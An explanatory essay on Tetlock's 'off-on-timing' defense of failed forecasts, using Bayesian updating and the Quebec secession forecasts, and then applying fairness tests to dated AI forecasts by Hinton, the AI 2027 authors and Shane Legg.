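# The off-on-timing defense: saying that a failed forecast was only early

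## Tetlock's evidence: how experts explained forecasts that failed

The off-on-timing defense is the claim that a predicted event that missed its date will still happen later. The psychologist Philip Tetlock encountered it repeatedly while tracking forecasts by specialists in politics and economics, a project he began in the 1980s and continued for almost 20 years. He described it in papers from 1998 and 1999 and in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) as one of several arguments that experts used to hold on to the reasoning behind their failed forecasts. People also use it to defend forecasts about stock markets and the arrival of new technology, including AI.

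For example, a man tells his neighbor in June that her old refrigerator will break down by Christmas. Christmas passes and the refrigerator still runs, so he says, "It will go. I was just early." He is probably right that it will fail, since every refrigerator eventually does. But he also predicted that it would fail within about six months, and his reply drops that claim and keeps only the safe one. If she bought a new refrigerator in July on his advice, his claim about the date cost her money.

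The word "early" describes the forecast, not the breakdown, because only the forecast set a date for the breakdown. The forecast was early only if the breakdown happens after Christmas. Until it does, calling the forecast early assumes what the neighbors disagree about. In January, she knows only that he was wrong about the period he named.

Tetlock gave some real cases in an interview with Van Nuys (2005), *Social Psychologist Dr. Philip Tetlock on the Predictive Errors of Political Experts*. Experts who had predicted that Canada would disintegrate said that it would happen soon. Those who had predicted that the Dow Jones stock index would reach 36,000, or who had long predicted the fall of the Castro regime in Cuba, could say that it would happen eventually. The Dow did pass 36,000 in November 2021, too late for an investor who had counted on it in the early 2000s.

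### The other defenses

Tetlock's term for any argument that shields a forecaster's view of the world from a forecast that failed is a belief-system defense. His list of them grew with the research. He counted four in the 1998 paper, *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses*, and five in *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, a paper of 1999 that reappeared as a book chapter in 2002. By 2005 there were seven, which LeCompte, in a chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, sets out:

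1. The test was flawed, for instance because the conditions that the forecast assumed never came about ("nobody tried real shock therapy").
2. An unlikely shock from outside broke the normal link between cause and effect.
3. It was a close call: the predicted event almost happened.
4. The forecast was off on timing: the event will still happen, only later.
5. Politics is hopelessly unpredictable, so one miss proves nothing about the forecaster's theory.
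6. It was the right mistake, an error on the safer side given the stakes.
7. It was plain bad luck.

Experts can use several of these defenses at once. In a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2007), Tetlock described Iraq War specialists who defended their failed predictions by saying that the war had almost gone their way, that they had made the right mistake, or that they would turn out to be right later. He saw the same problem he had found in the 1980s, when liberals were sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous, conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent, and neither camp changed its views in response to events.

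The timing defense requires less explanation than most of the others. A forecaster who claims a close call has to say what nearly happened, and historians can then examine, for example, how close the Moscow coup of August 1991 came to succeeding. One who blames an outside shock has to name the shock. A forecaster who says "not yet" doesn't have to explain what went wrong, and the claim is about a future that nobody can inspect. Unless the forecaster gives a new date, no later observation counts against the claim either. Tetlock told Van Nuys that the people who predicted the collapse of the Saudi government were still predicting it in 2005.

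### The study of 1998

Study 2 of the 1998 paper gives the best numbers on how often experts use this defense, and on whether those who were wrong use it more than those who were right. Tetlock asked specialists for five-year forecasts of whether Communist rule would last in the Soviet Union (asked in 1988), whether white minority rule would last in South Africa (1989), and whether Canada would stay united (1992). When the five years were up, he re-interviewed about 78% of them. He divided them into accurate and inaccurate forecasters and had both groups rate their agreement, on 9-point scales, with statements that expressed the various defenses. The statement for the timing defense was that outcomes other than the actual one "still might yet occur".

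The forecasters who misjudged the Soviet Union had expected the Communist Party to keep or tighten its hold on the country. Those who misjudged South Africa had expected white rule to continue or become more oppressive. Those who misjudged Canada made the opposite mistake, predicting the break-up of a country that stayed whole.

In *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, the economist Bryan Caplan summarizes the 1999 paper and reports that experts who had called themselves at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time.

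These are the average ratings for the timing item, where a higher number means more agreement:

| Subject of the forecast | Inaccurate specialists | Accurate specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| South Africa | 3.7 | 4.0 |
| Canada | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Overall | 6.1 | 4.5 |

Overall, the specialists who had been wrong agreed more strongly, by 1.6 points, that history might still take another course. The difference is statistically significant (p < .05), so a gap at least this large would occur less than one time in twenty if the two groups did not really differ.

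Most of the overall effect, however, comes from Canada. The gap between inaccurate and accurate specialists is 3.6 points for Canada and 1.4 for the Soviet Union, and there is no gap in the expected direction for South Africa. Without Canada, a simple average of the other two countries gives scores of about 5.1 for the inaccurate specialists and 4.5 for the accurate ones.

Inaccurate specialists' ratings of the timing defense were 8.0 for Canada, 6.4 for the Soviet Union and 3.7 for South Africa. Tetlock's figures do not establish why South Africa's rating was the lowest, but one plausible explanation is that events there had ruled out the predicted outcome. By the second interview, in or around 1994, South Africa had held its first election open to all races and Nelson Mandela was president, so a specialist could hardly describe the continuation of white minority rule as merely delayed.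 A Communist return in Moscow was still imaginable, and the 1999 paper gives the claim that the hardliners may yet prevail as an example of the timing defense. In Canada, nothing had happened to rule out the predicted break-up, so specialists could say it would come later without having to predict the reversal of any event.

On this reading, the South Africa specialists gave up one excuse but still made others, and some evidence supports this. Tetlock found that those who had expected white rule to persist tended to say that the country could easily have gone the other way without two exceptional leaders, Mandela and F. W. de Klerk. This is the close-call defense, which experts can still use after "not yet" has become absurd.

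The differences between groups could be due to chance, since the groups were small, ranging from 11 to 27 people. Assuming that ratings within a group had a standard deviation of two points, a figure that is not from the paper, groups of 11 and 27 would differ by 1.4 points or more about one time in twenty by chance alone. By that standard, the Canadian gap is unlikely to be chance, the Soviet gap is borderline, and the South African figures are compatible with a modest gap in either direction. Tetlock also did not re-interview somewhat more than a fifth of the specialists. If people who had been badly wrong were less willing to talk to him again, the inaccurate groups would contain too few of them.

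Another difficulty is that a high rating does not by itself show bias. The claim that an outcome "still might yet occur" is so weak that an unbiased expert could agree with it. The specialists on the Soviet Union whose forecasts were accurate averaged 5.0, the midpoint of the scale, although they had no failed forecast to protect.

Even the gap between the two groups need not reflect bias. An expert who thought Canada very likely to break up within five years had reasons, some of which still hold after the five years have passed. That expert should still consider a break-up more likely than a colleague who never saw much danger of it. Tetlock himself warned against dismissing every reply of this kind as rationalization. Telling a fair "not yet" from a self-serving one requires looking at what happened to the experts' confidence.

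### What the defense did for its users

After five years of events that contradicted their forecasts, the inaccurate specialists still trusted their original reading of the forces at work in each country almost as much as the accurate specialists did. Tetlock asked both groups to rate that trust, again on a 9-point scale. The accurate specialists averaged 6.8 and the inaccurate ones 6.5. By country, the averages ranged from 6.5 to 7.6 for the accurate group and from 6.3 to 7.1 for the inaccurate group.

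Tetlock also measured the experts' need for closure, a preference for quick, firm answers over open questions. Psychologists say that people with a high need for closure "seize" on the first explanation that will serve, then "freeze" on it when contrary evidence appears. Tetlock expected such people to like simple theories, to forecast confidently from them and to defend the forecasts when they failed.

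The correlations were as Tetlock expected, though not large. Need for closure correlated with use of the timing defense at r = .27, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, so the two measures share about 7% of their variation (.27 squared). Need for closure also correlated with retained confidence at .39, but that correlation fell to .14 once Tetlock controlled for the defense, in effect by comparing experts who had relied on it to a similar degree. This drop would be expected if people who dislike open questions stay confident by saying that a failed forecast was only early, and so see no reason to reconsider.

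In any single group of people, controlling for one variable that correlates at .27 with need for closure cannot reduce a correlation of .39 below about .29. The fall to .14 suggests that the control included other defenses as well, or that the correlations come from different groups of experts. The figures are better evidence about belief-system defenses in general than about the timing defense alone.

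These findings are also only correlations within a questionnaire, and nobody randomly assigned experts to use the defense, so confidence could lead experts to use it rather than the reverse. An expert who remains confident for a separate reason, such as a good record on other questions, will naturally also think that the predicted event may still happen.

The 1999 paper strengthens the case somewhat. In it, Tetlock found that the more confident experts had been at the outset, the more they used defenses when the forecast failed. Inaccurate experts who relied heavily on defenses tended not to revise their confidence, while those who did not rely on them did revise it. This comparison is stronger evidence than the 1998 averages because it shows that some experts did revise their confidence after a failed forecast. It is still a correlation, though, and the experts who kept their confidence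 may have had sounder defenses.

That charitable reading is hard to extend to the whole group because the excuses were one-sided. Caplan notes that experts who had been wrong often called themselves almost right, while experts who had been right very rarely admitted to having been almost wrong. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, found the same pattern in the book, where forecasters excused their own misses as near misses but almost never excused a rival's that way. If a theory can be sound even though its prediction failed, that should apply to other people's theories too. This evidence concerns near misses, and the timing item may be a partial exception, since the accurate specialists of 1998 gave lukewarm agreement that another outcome might come.

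Some experts did not need a defense, because they misremembered their forecasts. LeCompte reports that experts recalled their own forecasts as more accurate than they had been and other people's as less accurate.

A drop in confidence from 6.8 to 6.5 looks small, but the 1998 ratings don't show how much confidence the inaccurate specialists should have lost. Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, supplies a standard for this. It also replaces need for closure, as the main way of telling experts apart, with a broader contrast between hedgehogs and foxes. Tetlock took the labels from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who was quoting a line of Greek verse: the fox knows many things, the hedgehog one big thing. Hedgehogs are experts who apply one big idea everywhere, while foxes combine many small ideas and, according to the description accompanying the book's 2017 edition,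 are better able to improvise as events change.

Hedgehogs relied more on belief-system defenses after serious mistakes, according to LeCompte. They also predicted more change than foxes did, and more than actually occurred. Predicting too much change leaves room for the timing defense, because as long as the old order survives, a forecaster who predicted its collapse or overthrow can keep saying that it is still coming.

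Tetlock judged how experts revised their beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for updating a belief in the light of evidence. The theorem calculates how confident an expert should be in her view of the world once the outcome is known, based on how sure she was beforehand, how probable the outcome was if her view is right, and how probable it was if her view is wrong. LeCompte and Collins both report that after a forecast failed, foxes moved 59% of the way toward the confidence they should have had, and hedgehogs moved 19%. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in their view after the forecast failed.

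LeCompte adds that after a successful forecast, hedgehogs moved 80% of the distance and foxes 60%. Foxes responded to success and failure at about the same rate, somewhat too slowly in both cases. Hedgehogs responded about four times as strongly to success as to failure. General stubbornness would not produce this difference, because a stubborn person would be slow to respond to either.

In an invented example, a specialist is 80% sure of her account of Canadian politics. Canada has a 90% chance of breaking up within five years if her account is right, compared with 40% if the rival account is right. Five years later, Canada is intact. That outcome had a probability of 10% on her account and 60% on the rival one, so her confidence should fall to (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6), or 40%, a drop of 40 percentage points. A fox who made 59% of that drop would still be about 56% sure, and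 a hedgehog who made 19% of it would be about 72% sure.

The book's percentages cover failed forecasts whichever defense the expert offered, so they do not measure the effect of "not yet" alone. The same invented numbers illustrate how that defense could reduce an expert's loss of confidence. Suppose the specialist now says that her account only ever implied a break-up sooner or later, and that five quiet years were as likely as not. After seeing what happened, she has raised its probability under her account from 10% to 50%. With 0.5 in the formula instead of 0.1, her confidence falls by three points, to 77%, instead of by 40.

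## When "not yet" is a fair reply: the forecast that Canada would break up

Some of the specialists whom Tetlock questioned in 1992 expected, with some reason, that Quebec would have left Canada by 1997. Quebec, whose people mostly speak French, had already voted on sovereignty in 1980, when the No side won by 702,140 votes, according to Élections Québec's *Referendum on the 1980 sovereignty association proposal for Quebec*. Two later constitutional agreements meant to satisfy the province failed. Voters rejected the second, the Charlottetown Accord, in October 1992, and the No share in Quebec was about 57%, based on the counts in Élections Québec's *Referendum on the Charlottetown constitutional accord*. The quarrel alienated many Quebecers, which helped bring the separatist Parti Québécois (PQ) back to power, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Referendum (1995)*. Its premier,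 Jacques Parizeau, promised a new referendum for 1995.

The No side won the 1995 referendum too, with 50.58% of the valid votes. Élections Québec's *1995 referendum on Québec’s accession to sovereignty* gives the official margin as 54,288 votes out of almost 4.7 million, on a turnout of 93.52%. If 27,145 people had voted Yes instead of No, the sovereigntists would have won. Canada was still whole when the forecast's five years ended in 1997. According to Tetlock, specialists who had predicted the break-up replied that a third attempt would succeed, and they gave the timing defense its highest rating in the 1998 study.

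Their reply was a conditional forecast, of the form "if A happens, B will follow". Nobody has been able to test it, because Quebec has not held a third referendum. One now looks closer than it has for at least a decade. The PQ, which had fallen to three seats in 2022, won the provincial election of October 5, 2026, helped by a desire for change after eight years under another party (The Canadian Press, *Five takeways from Quebec election as Parti Québécois forms minority government*, 2026). It took 59 seats, five short of a majority (Global News, 2026).

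During the campaign, the party's leader, Paul St-Pierre Plamondon, planned a referendum for 2029 or 2030, according to The Canadian Press' *Parti Québécois leader says sovereignty referendum would cost $130 million* (2026). He alluded to that promise again in his inaugural address as premier on December 2. He has said the vote will have to wait until Donald Trump leaves office in 2029, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec premier promises in speech to cut immigration, defend province against Ottawa* (2026).

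His government may not last that long, because it needs opposition votes to survive. The political scientist Daniel Béland, quoted in The Associated Press' *Quebec separatists vowing independence vote win an election* (2026), puts support for independence at about 30%, low by historical standards, and attributes the PQ's victory to a divided field of parties. According to a survey reported in Global News' *Poll suggests PQ referendum pledge cost party majority* (2026), the referendum pledge may have kept the party from winning a majority. The Yes side would start a third campaign far below the 49.42% it won in 1995.

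### How much a miss should cost

The specialists of 1992 could fairly go on thinking that Quebec might leave, but not with the same confidence. Bayes' theorem gives a short rule for how much confidence they should have lost. It compares two views by their survival probabilities. A survival probability is the probability that a view gave, in advance, to the event not having happened by a certain date. When the date passes and nothing has happened:

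odds on the first view after the miss = odds before × (survival probability on the first view ÷ survival probability on the rival view)

Suppose, using invented figures, that one view gave an 80% chance of secession by 1997, a rival view gave 10%, and an observer in 1992 thought the two views equally likely to be right. Their survival probabilities are 0.2 and 0.9, so after the miss, the first view's probability of being right falls from 50% to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or 18%. If the first view had given secession only a 20% chance by 1997, its survival probability would have been 0.8, and its probability of being right would have fallen only to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or 47%. A missed date therefore counts much more against a bold forecast than against a cautious one.

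The observer should also lower her estimate of the event itself. She started with a 45% chance of secession by the deadline, halfway between 80% and 10%. If each view's figure also applies to the next five years, her estimate for that period after the miss is 18% of 80% plus 82% of 10%, or about 23%. Secession may still happen, but she should consider it about half as likely as she did before.

By the same arithmetic, Quebec's secession in 2031 would not vindicate the forecast of 1992, though the specialists who predicted it would probably feel vindicated. Suppose that both views describe a steady risk of secession, 80% in every five years on the first view and 10% on the rival. If Canada is still whole in 2027, it will have come through seven such periods. On the first view, the probability of this was 0.2 to the seventh power, about 1 in 78,000. On the rival, it was 0.9 to the seventh power,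 about 48%. Secession in the eighth period would then favor the first view by a factor of eight, but the rival would still be ahead by more than 4,000 to 1, because a small, steady risk is much more likely than a large one to produce decades of calm before a break-up.

The specialists could answer that they never meant the risk was steady, and that most of the danger fell in the years just after the constitutional agreements failed. In that case a secession in 2031 would need other causes, and it would not show that they had read the early 1990s correctly. The province that leaves might also be Alberta rather than Quebec. Alberta scheduled a vote for October 19, 2026 on whether to hold its own referendum on separation. If it seceded, "Canada will break up" would come true for reasons that had little to do with the 1992 forecast.

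### Hope in a fruitless search

An event can become less likely to happen at all and, at the same time, more likely to happen soon. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994) worked out the mathematics of this in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* and then tested whether people understand it.

If an event has a 70% chance of ever happening, spread evenly over the next ten years, we can represent its chances with 100 tickets, seven for each year and 30 marked "never". After five years without the event, 35 tickets are ruled out and 65 remain. Of those, 35 are for later years, so the chance that the event ever happens has fallen from 70% to 35/65, or 54%. But seven of the 65 are for the coming year, so the chance for that year has risen from 7% to 11%.

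In general, if an event initially has probability L of ever happening, spread evenly over n periods, after i periods without the event the chance that it ever happens is L(n − i) / (n − iL), and the chance that it happens in the next period is L / (n − iL).

In one example, a geneticist was told that his dean might telephone between 10 and 11 in the morning. He was examining flies, which he had to put to sleep with ether one bottle at a time, and an interruption would let them wake and escape. By 10:30 he was right to think it less and less likely that the dean would call, yet he was also right to grow more and more nervous about starting another bottle.

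Most people do not reason this way when they see the problem on paper. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems about a letter that was probably in one of eight desk drawers, or a bus that was probably still running. Each student answered one question about the long-run chance and one about the next step. Only 12 gave answers in which the long-run chance fell and the short-run chance rose, and none gave a correct set of numbers. The most common error was to leave the long-run chance where it had started. One student wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" This error appeared in 43 of the 122 answers.

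That student made the same mistake as a forecaster who uses the timing defense and stays fully confident. Both are right that what they expect may still turn up, but they ignore the places where it has already failed to appear.

The mistake was easier to correct in the desk problem than in the bus problem. When the researchers redrew the desk with ten drawers, including two locked ones that represented the chance that the letter was somewhere else, a third of a new group answered correctly. In a later group of 109, 44% solved the long-run version and 67% the short-run one. But no one in either group then solved the bus problem, which has the same structure. A missed forecast is more like the bus problem than the desk problem. The participants were students working on a puzzle, though, and specialists who think about one country for years may do better.

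In the ten-year example, the short-run chance rises because there is a last possible year and each quiet year brings it closer. The events in political forecasts seldom have such a limit, and Quebec's separation has none. When a risk is steady but its size is unknown, each quiet year makes the next look safer, as in the fall from 45% to 23% above. A forecaster who says "any day now" after a miss therefore needs a reason to believe that time is running out for the event.

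### Tests of a fair "not yet"

Taken together, these results suggest five tests for the reply, and the Quebec forecast shows how each one works.

1. The original forecast gave later dates a real probability. A specialist who said in 1992 that Quebec had a 50% chance of leaving by 1997, and a further 30% chance of leaving in the ten years after that, could fairly point to the 30%. One who gave 95% to the first five years left almost nothing for later, and by saying "not yet" she is making a new forecast.
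2. The causes are still at work, and the outcome is still possible. Quebec passes this test only in part. St-Pierre Plamondon still complains of linguistic and cultural decline within Canada, and of a federal government that abuses its powers. But The Associated Press also reports that Trump's tariffs, and his talk of making Canada the 51st state, have given some French-speaking Quebecers a new reason to stay.
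3. The forecaster's confidence falls by about the amount that the updating rule requires. Anyone can check this if she states her confidence in her view both before the deadline and after it.
4. She gives a new date and a new probability. "A third attempt will succeed" contains neither.
5. She allows her rivals the same excuse. After the PQ fell to three seats in 2022, an opponent might have predicted that the party would be finished by the next election. If believers in secession may say "not yet", so may he.

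Setting a new date is hard because secession requires several things to happen in sequence. To use invented figures again, a forecaster who sees a 40% chance of a referendum by the end of 2030, and a 20% chance that Yes wins if it is held, should put the chance of a Yes vote by then at 8%. She should also decide whether a Yes vote alone would make her forecast correct. The 1995 question was whether Quebec should become sovereign after formally offering Canada a new partnership, so talks would have come between a Yes vote and any departure.

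Imagining in detail how an event could happen can make people more confident in it than they should be. Around the time of the Quebec referendum, Tetlock had experts break the question of Canada's future into many branches, with different election results, referendum outcomes and economic conditions. Their probabilities for the simple question had added up to 1, as they must. Collins reports that their probabilities for the branches added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 for foxes. An expert whose forecast has just missed its deadline, and who then imagines how Quebec might still leave, risks the same inflation. She can guard against it by also listing the ways Quebec could stay and making all the probabilities add up to 1.

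### Forecasts without a date

A forecast that has lost its date can be confirmed but never refuted. If the forecast is only that "Quebec will secede some day", there is always another year to wait. The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific claim must be open to refutation, discussed a similar kind of claim in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), the claim that something exists, with no limit of place or time. A single white raven would prove that white ravens exist, but no number of black ones would prove that they don't, because there is always somewhere else to look.

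An undated forecast can still be true, and someone may have good grounds for it, but we learn nothing about it as the years pass. In the ticket example, the long-run chance fell from 70% to 54% only because the forecaster had assigned tickets to the five years that passed. If a forecaster assigns no tickets to particular years, there are none to remove as those years pass, so the chance never has to fall.

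Writing on Econlib in 2014, Bryan Caplan criticized an example from *The Economist*. A 2013 editorial had called it "at best premature, at worst wrong" to think the Arab Spring doomed, and added that the journey to democracy might take decades. Caplan objected that the editorial gave no measure of success and made no testable prediction. He asked whether the rise of the Islamic State showed that the magazine had been wrong, and what would follow if the group held Syria and Iraq for ten years, but the editorial contained no answer to either question.

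How much the missing date matters depends on what people wanted the forecast for. A company deciding in 1992 whether to move its head office out of Montreal needed to know about the next few years. If it moved because it expected Quebec to secede by 1997, a secession in 2031 would not justify the expense. The date mattered much less to lawmakers working out the terms on which a province might leave. Canada's Parliament passed a law on that subject, the Clarity Act, in 2000, and its rules will be as useful in 2030 as they would have been in 2001. A specialist who said "not yet" in 1997 was therefore still giving lawmakers useful advice.

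### What can be said for the forecasters

Tetlock's caution in the 1998 paper, that belief-system defenses may be defensible, applies to the Quebec case. The 18% figure above reflects only that Quebec had not seceded by 1997. An observer also knew that it had come within 54,288 votes of a Yes. Suppose the first view had given 80% to secession, 15% to a narrow defeat in a referendum and 5% to anything calmer, while the rival had given 10%, 10% and 80%. A narrow defeat was then 1.5 times as probable on the first view as on the rival, so an observer who began undecided between them should have ended up 60% confident in the first view, even though its forecast had failed.

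So a missed forecast can, in principle, leave its author's view better supported. But the calculation depends on figures that the forecaster needed to write down before the vote, and few forecasters do that. It also stops in 1997, and it should include the nearly three decades without a third referendum, which count against that view.

In Cato Unbound's *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock offer another argument for bold forecasters. They suggest that hedgehogs make a disproportionate share of the correct calls when something really surprising happens. But hedgehogs also have a high rate of false alarms, and Gardner and Tetlock call it a value judgment whether the hits justify them. They are more skeptical of the argument that hedgehogs would do better with conditional forecasts. When the outcome doesn't happen, such forecasters can always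 insist that the conditions were not quite the ones they had meant. If a third vote failed, for example, a specialist who had promised it would succeed could say that the question was badly worded or that the campaign came at the wrong moment.

In Chapter 6 of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock tests the hedgehogs' excuses by rescoring the forecasts, giving partial credit where experts claimed that a wrong forecast had been a near miss. This helped hedgehogs more than foxes, because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse. But LeCompte reports that only implausibly large credits closed the gap in accuracy between the two groups. Strict marking alone therefore doesn't explain the hedgehogs' poor record. The test treats near misses as a whole, so it doesn't show how much credit a claim of bad timing deserves on its own.

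Some hedgehogs made the timing defense for all their forecasts at once. They said the questions covered too short a period and that long-run trends would prove them right. Collins relays the objection that the hedgehogs held very different ideologies and expected different futures, so only a few of them could be right about where the world was heading, however long Tetlock waited.

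## Dated forecasts about AI: radiologists, AI 2027 and how to score them

Forecasts about AI often have dates close enough to check, and one of the best known has already missed its date. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. The New Republic (2024) quotes him as saying it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning, the method behind most modern AI, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

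The five years in Hinton's forecast ended in 2021, and the ten years in 2026. AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* reports that he told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong on the timing but not the direction.

### Three claims in one forecast

Whether that reply is fair depends on which claim it defends. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience in 2016, distinguishes between Hinton's prediction that AI would take over diagnosis from scans and his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also assumed that radiologists would have too little left to do once AI read the scans.

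Hinton may yet be right about reading scans. In June 2026 he said that regulators had approved about a hundred AI systems for interpreting scans and that radiologists used them a lot (Big Technology, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026). But a tool can win approval without outperforming radiologists. Deena Mousa, in an article Gans quotes, reports that most models detect a single finding in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover a modest part of a day's work. Hinton still speaks of AI reading nearly all scans as a future development, so by his own account this part of his forecast is late.

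Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, cites an estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 active job postings for radiologists, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists are still in demand partly because Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. Hospitals would therefore still need radiologists even if AI read scans better. This makes the headcount good evidence against the claim about jobs but weak evidence about how well AI reads scans.

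Hinton's advice depended most on the date. Becoming a specialized radiologist takes ten or eleven years of training after college, so a graduate who took the advice in 2016 and chose another career would otherwise be starting work about now, during a shortage. The New Republic's writer, then in the second year of hospital training, knew a few people who had made that choice because of such predictions. If AI reads nearly every scan in 2040, people who ignored Hinton may have shorter careers than they hoped, but the advice will still have worsened a shortage in the 2020s.

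Hinton went further in the 2026 interview than he had in 2025. When the interviewer suggested that he was just early, he agreed, but said he was "way early because I didn't understand enough". He gave two reasons. First, demand for scans is elastic, meaning that people want many more of them when the price falls. For example, if AI halved the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals then ordered three times as many scans, they would need 50% more of radiologists' time. Second, he had misjudged the job. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans. According to Gans, radiologists spend only about a third of their time on diagnosis and the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching.

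Moving the forecast to a later date does not correct these errors, because they are about causes. If Hinton had misjudged only the speed of deep learning, better AI would still reduce the number of radiologists, as his advice assumed. But if cheaper readings lead to more scans, better AI may keep radiologists busy, at least for as long as the law or hard cases require them. Hinton now says he doesn't know whether there will be more radiologists or fewer, so he no longer claims to have been right about the direction of the change in jobs.

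The predicted event has also changed. In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would do better than radiologists. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he expected AI to match them in another 10 or 15 years. In 2025 he expected a combination of AI and a radiologist to do most of the reading, and in 2026 he expected AI to do nearly all of it. Of these three replies, only the 2023 reply has a new date.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

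In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming, then AI research, and soon far surpasses people. The year in the title, which readers may take as the predicted date, was the writers' mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance of this happening, were later.

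The mode and median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance of arrival in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is in 2029, and she gives only a 30% chance of arrival by the end of 2027.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, list their past median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when they began drafting the AI 2027 scenario in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication. Lifland's median at publication was 2031. Both therefore gave AGI less than a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 when the scenario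 was published.

They have since moved their medians both earlier and later. The last two rows draw on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

| Date of revision | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July 2025 | | 2033 | Corrections to their model; evidence that AI tools had slowed some programmers down |
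| August 2025 | End of 2029 | | A conversation with another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario (Kokotajlo); early results from a new model (Lifland) |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Results of the new model, with Lifland's own adjustments |
| April 2026 | About 1.5 years earlier | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete; new AI models |
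| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New estimates based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue |

None of these revisions excuses a missed date yet, because 2027 has not begun. They also do well on the Quebec case's tests for a fair "not yet", since each comes with a new date and nearly all with a reason that others can examine. The July 2025 revision included an admission of mistakes in the model. The August 2025 revision has the least detailed public reason, a conversation, though Kokotajlo pointed readers to Greenblatt's argument. The April 2026 revision counts most in the group's favor, because people who were only protecting a forecast would have little reason to move the date earlier again after months of criticism for moving it later.

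A forecaster who only postpones also keeps the predicted event about the same number of years away. In November 2020 Kokotajlo put a 50% chance on AI passing a "point of no return" by 2030, ten years away. In January 2026 his median for AGI was five years away, and after the April revision it was a little over three. The two events are not identical, but the predicted date has hardly moved later.

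Several newspapers reported a delay by comparing the old mode, 2027, with the new medians. Lifland and colleagues objected to this in January 2026, and the record supports them, though they concede that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median moved more than two years later during 2025, so the newspapers were right that the forecast had moved later, but they got the size of the change wrong.

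Two statements in the August 2026 update could later become excuses. The first is a new condition on the forecasts, that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If a date passes after some new regulation, the forecasters could say that the forecast was never tested. Announcing the condition in advance is fair, but it applies only to forecasts made from then on, and the forecasters would need to say how much regulation counts as a slowdown.

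The other concerns the forecast about public attention to AI, which Lifland and colleagues call their biggest predictive error. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. This resembles the defense that the test was flawed. A reader objected that the prediction was wrong in substance as well as by the survey, and that AI seemed more prominent to the forecasters because they hear mostly from people who already care about it.

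Overall, they estimate that events are moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. At 75%, AI would take over programming at the leading company in mid-2027.

### Legg's forecast of 2028

Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, has kept to nearly the same dates for much longer. At the end of 2009, he wrote in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) that for ten years he had been predicting roughly human-level AGI in 2025. After working out his beliefs more carefully, he gave 2025 as the mode, 2028 as the average and 2018 to 2036 as his 90% confidence range. In an interview on the forum LessWrong, Legg (2011) gave human-level machine intelligence a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. TIME also reports his claim that the forecast is more than two decades old, though for the years before 2009 this rests on his own account.

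The middle of Legg's forecast barely moved between 2009 and 2011, but the late end moved much later. In 2009 he gave about a 5% chance to dates after 2036, assuming his range left equal chances on either side. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050.

Legg also made a shorter-term forecast. On the last day of 2011, he wrote that he expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple new problems. When the eight years were up, a commenter on the interview could find no such unified system. Others later suggested that Gato, which DeepMind presented in 2022, had fulfilled the forecast about three years late, and one added that somebody could probably have built it by 2019 with enough effort. Those readers were offering the timing defense and the close-call defense on Legg's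 behalf. The timing defense is better supported here than usual because they could point to a system that existed.

More recently, Legg gave "minimal AGI" a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would follow three to six years later and cover the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories.

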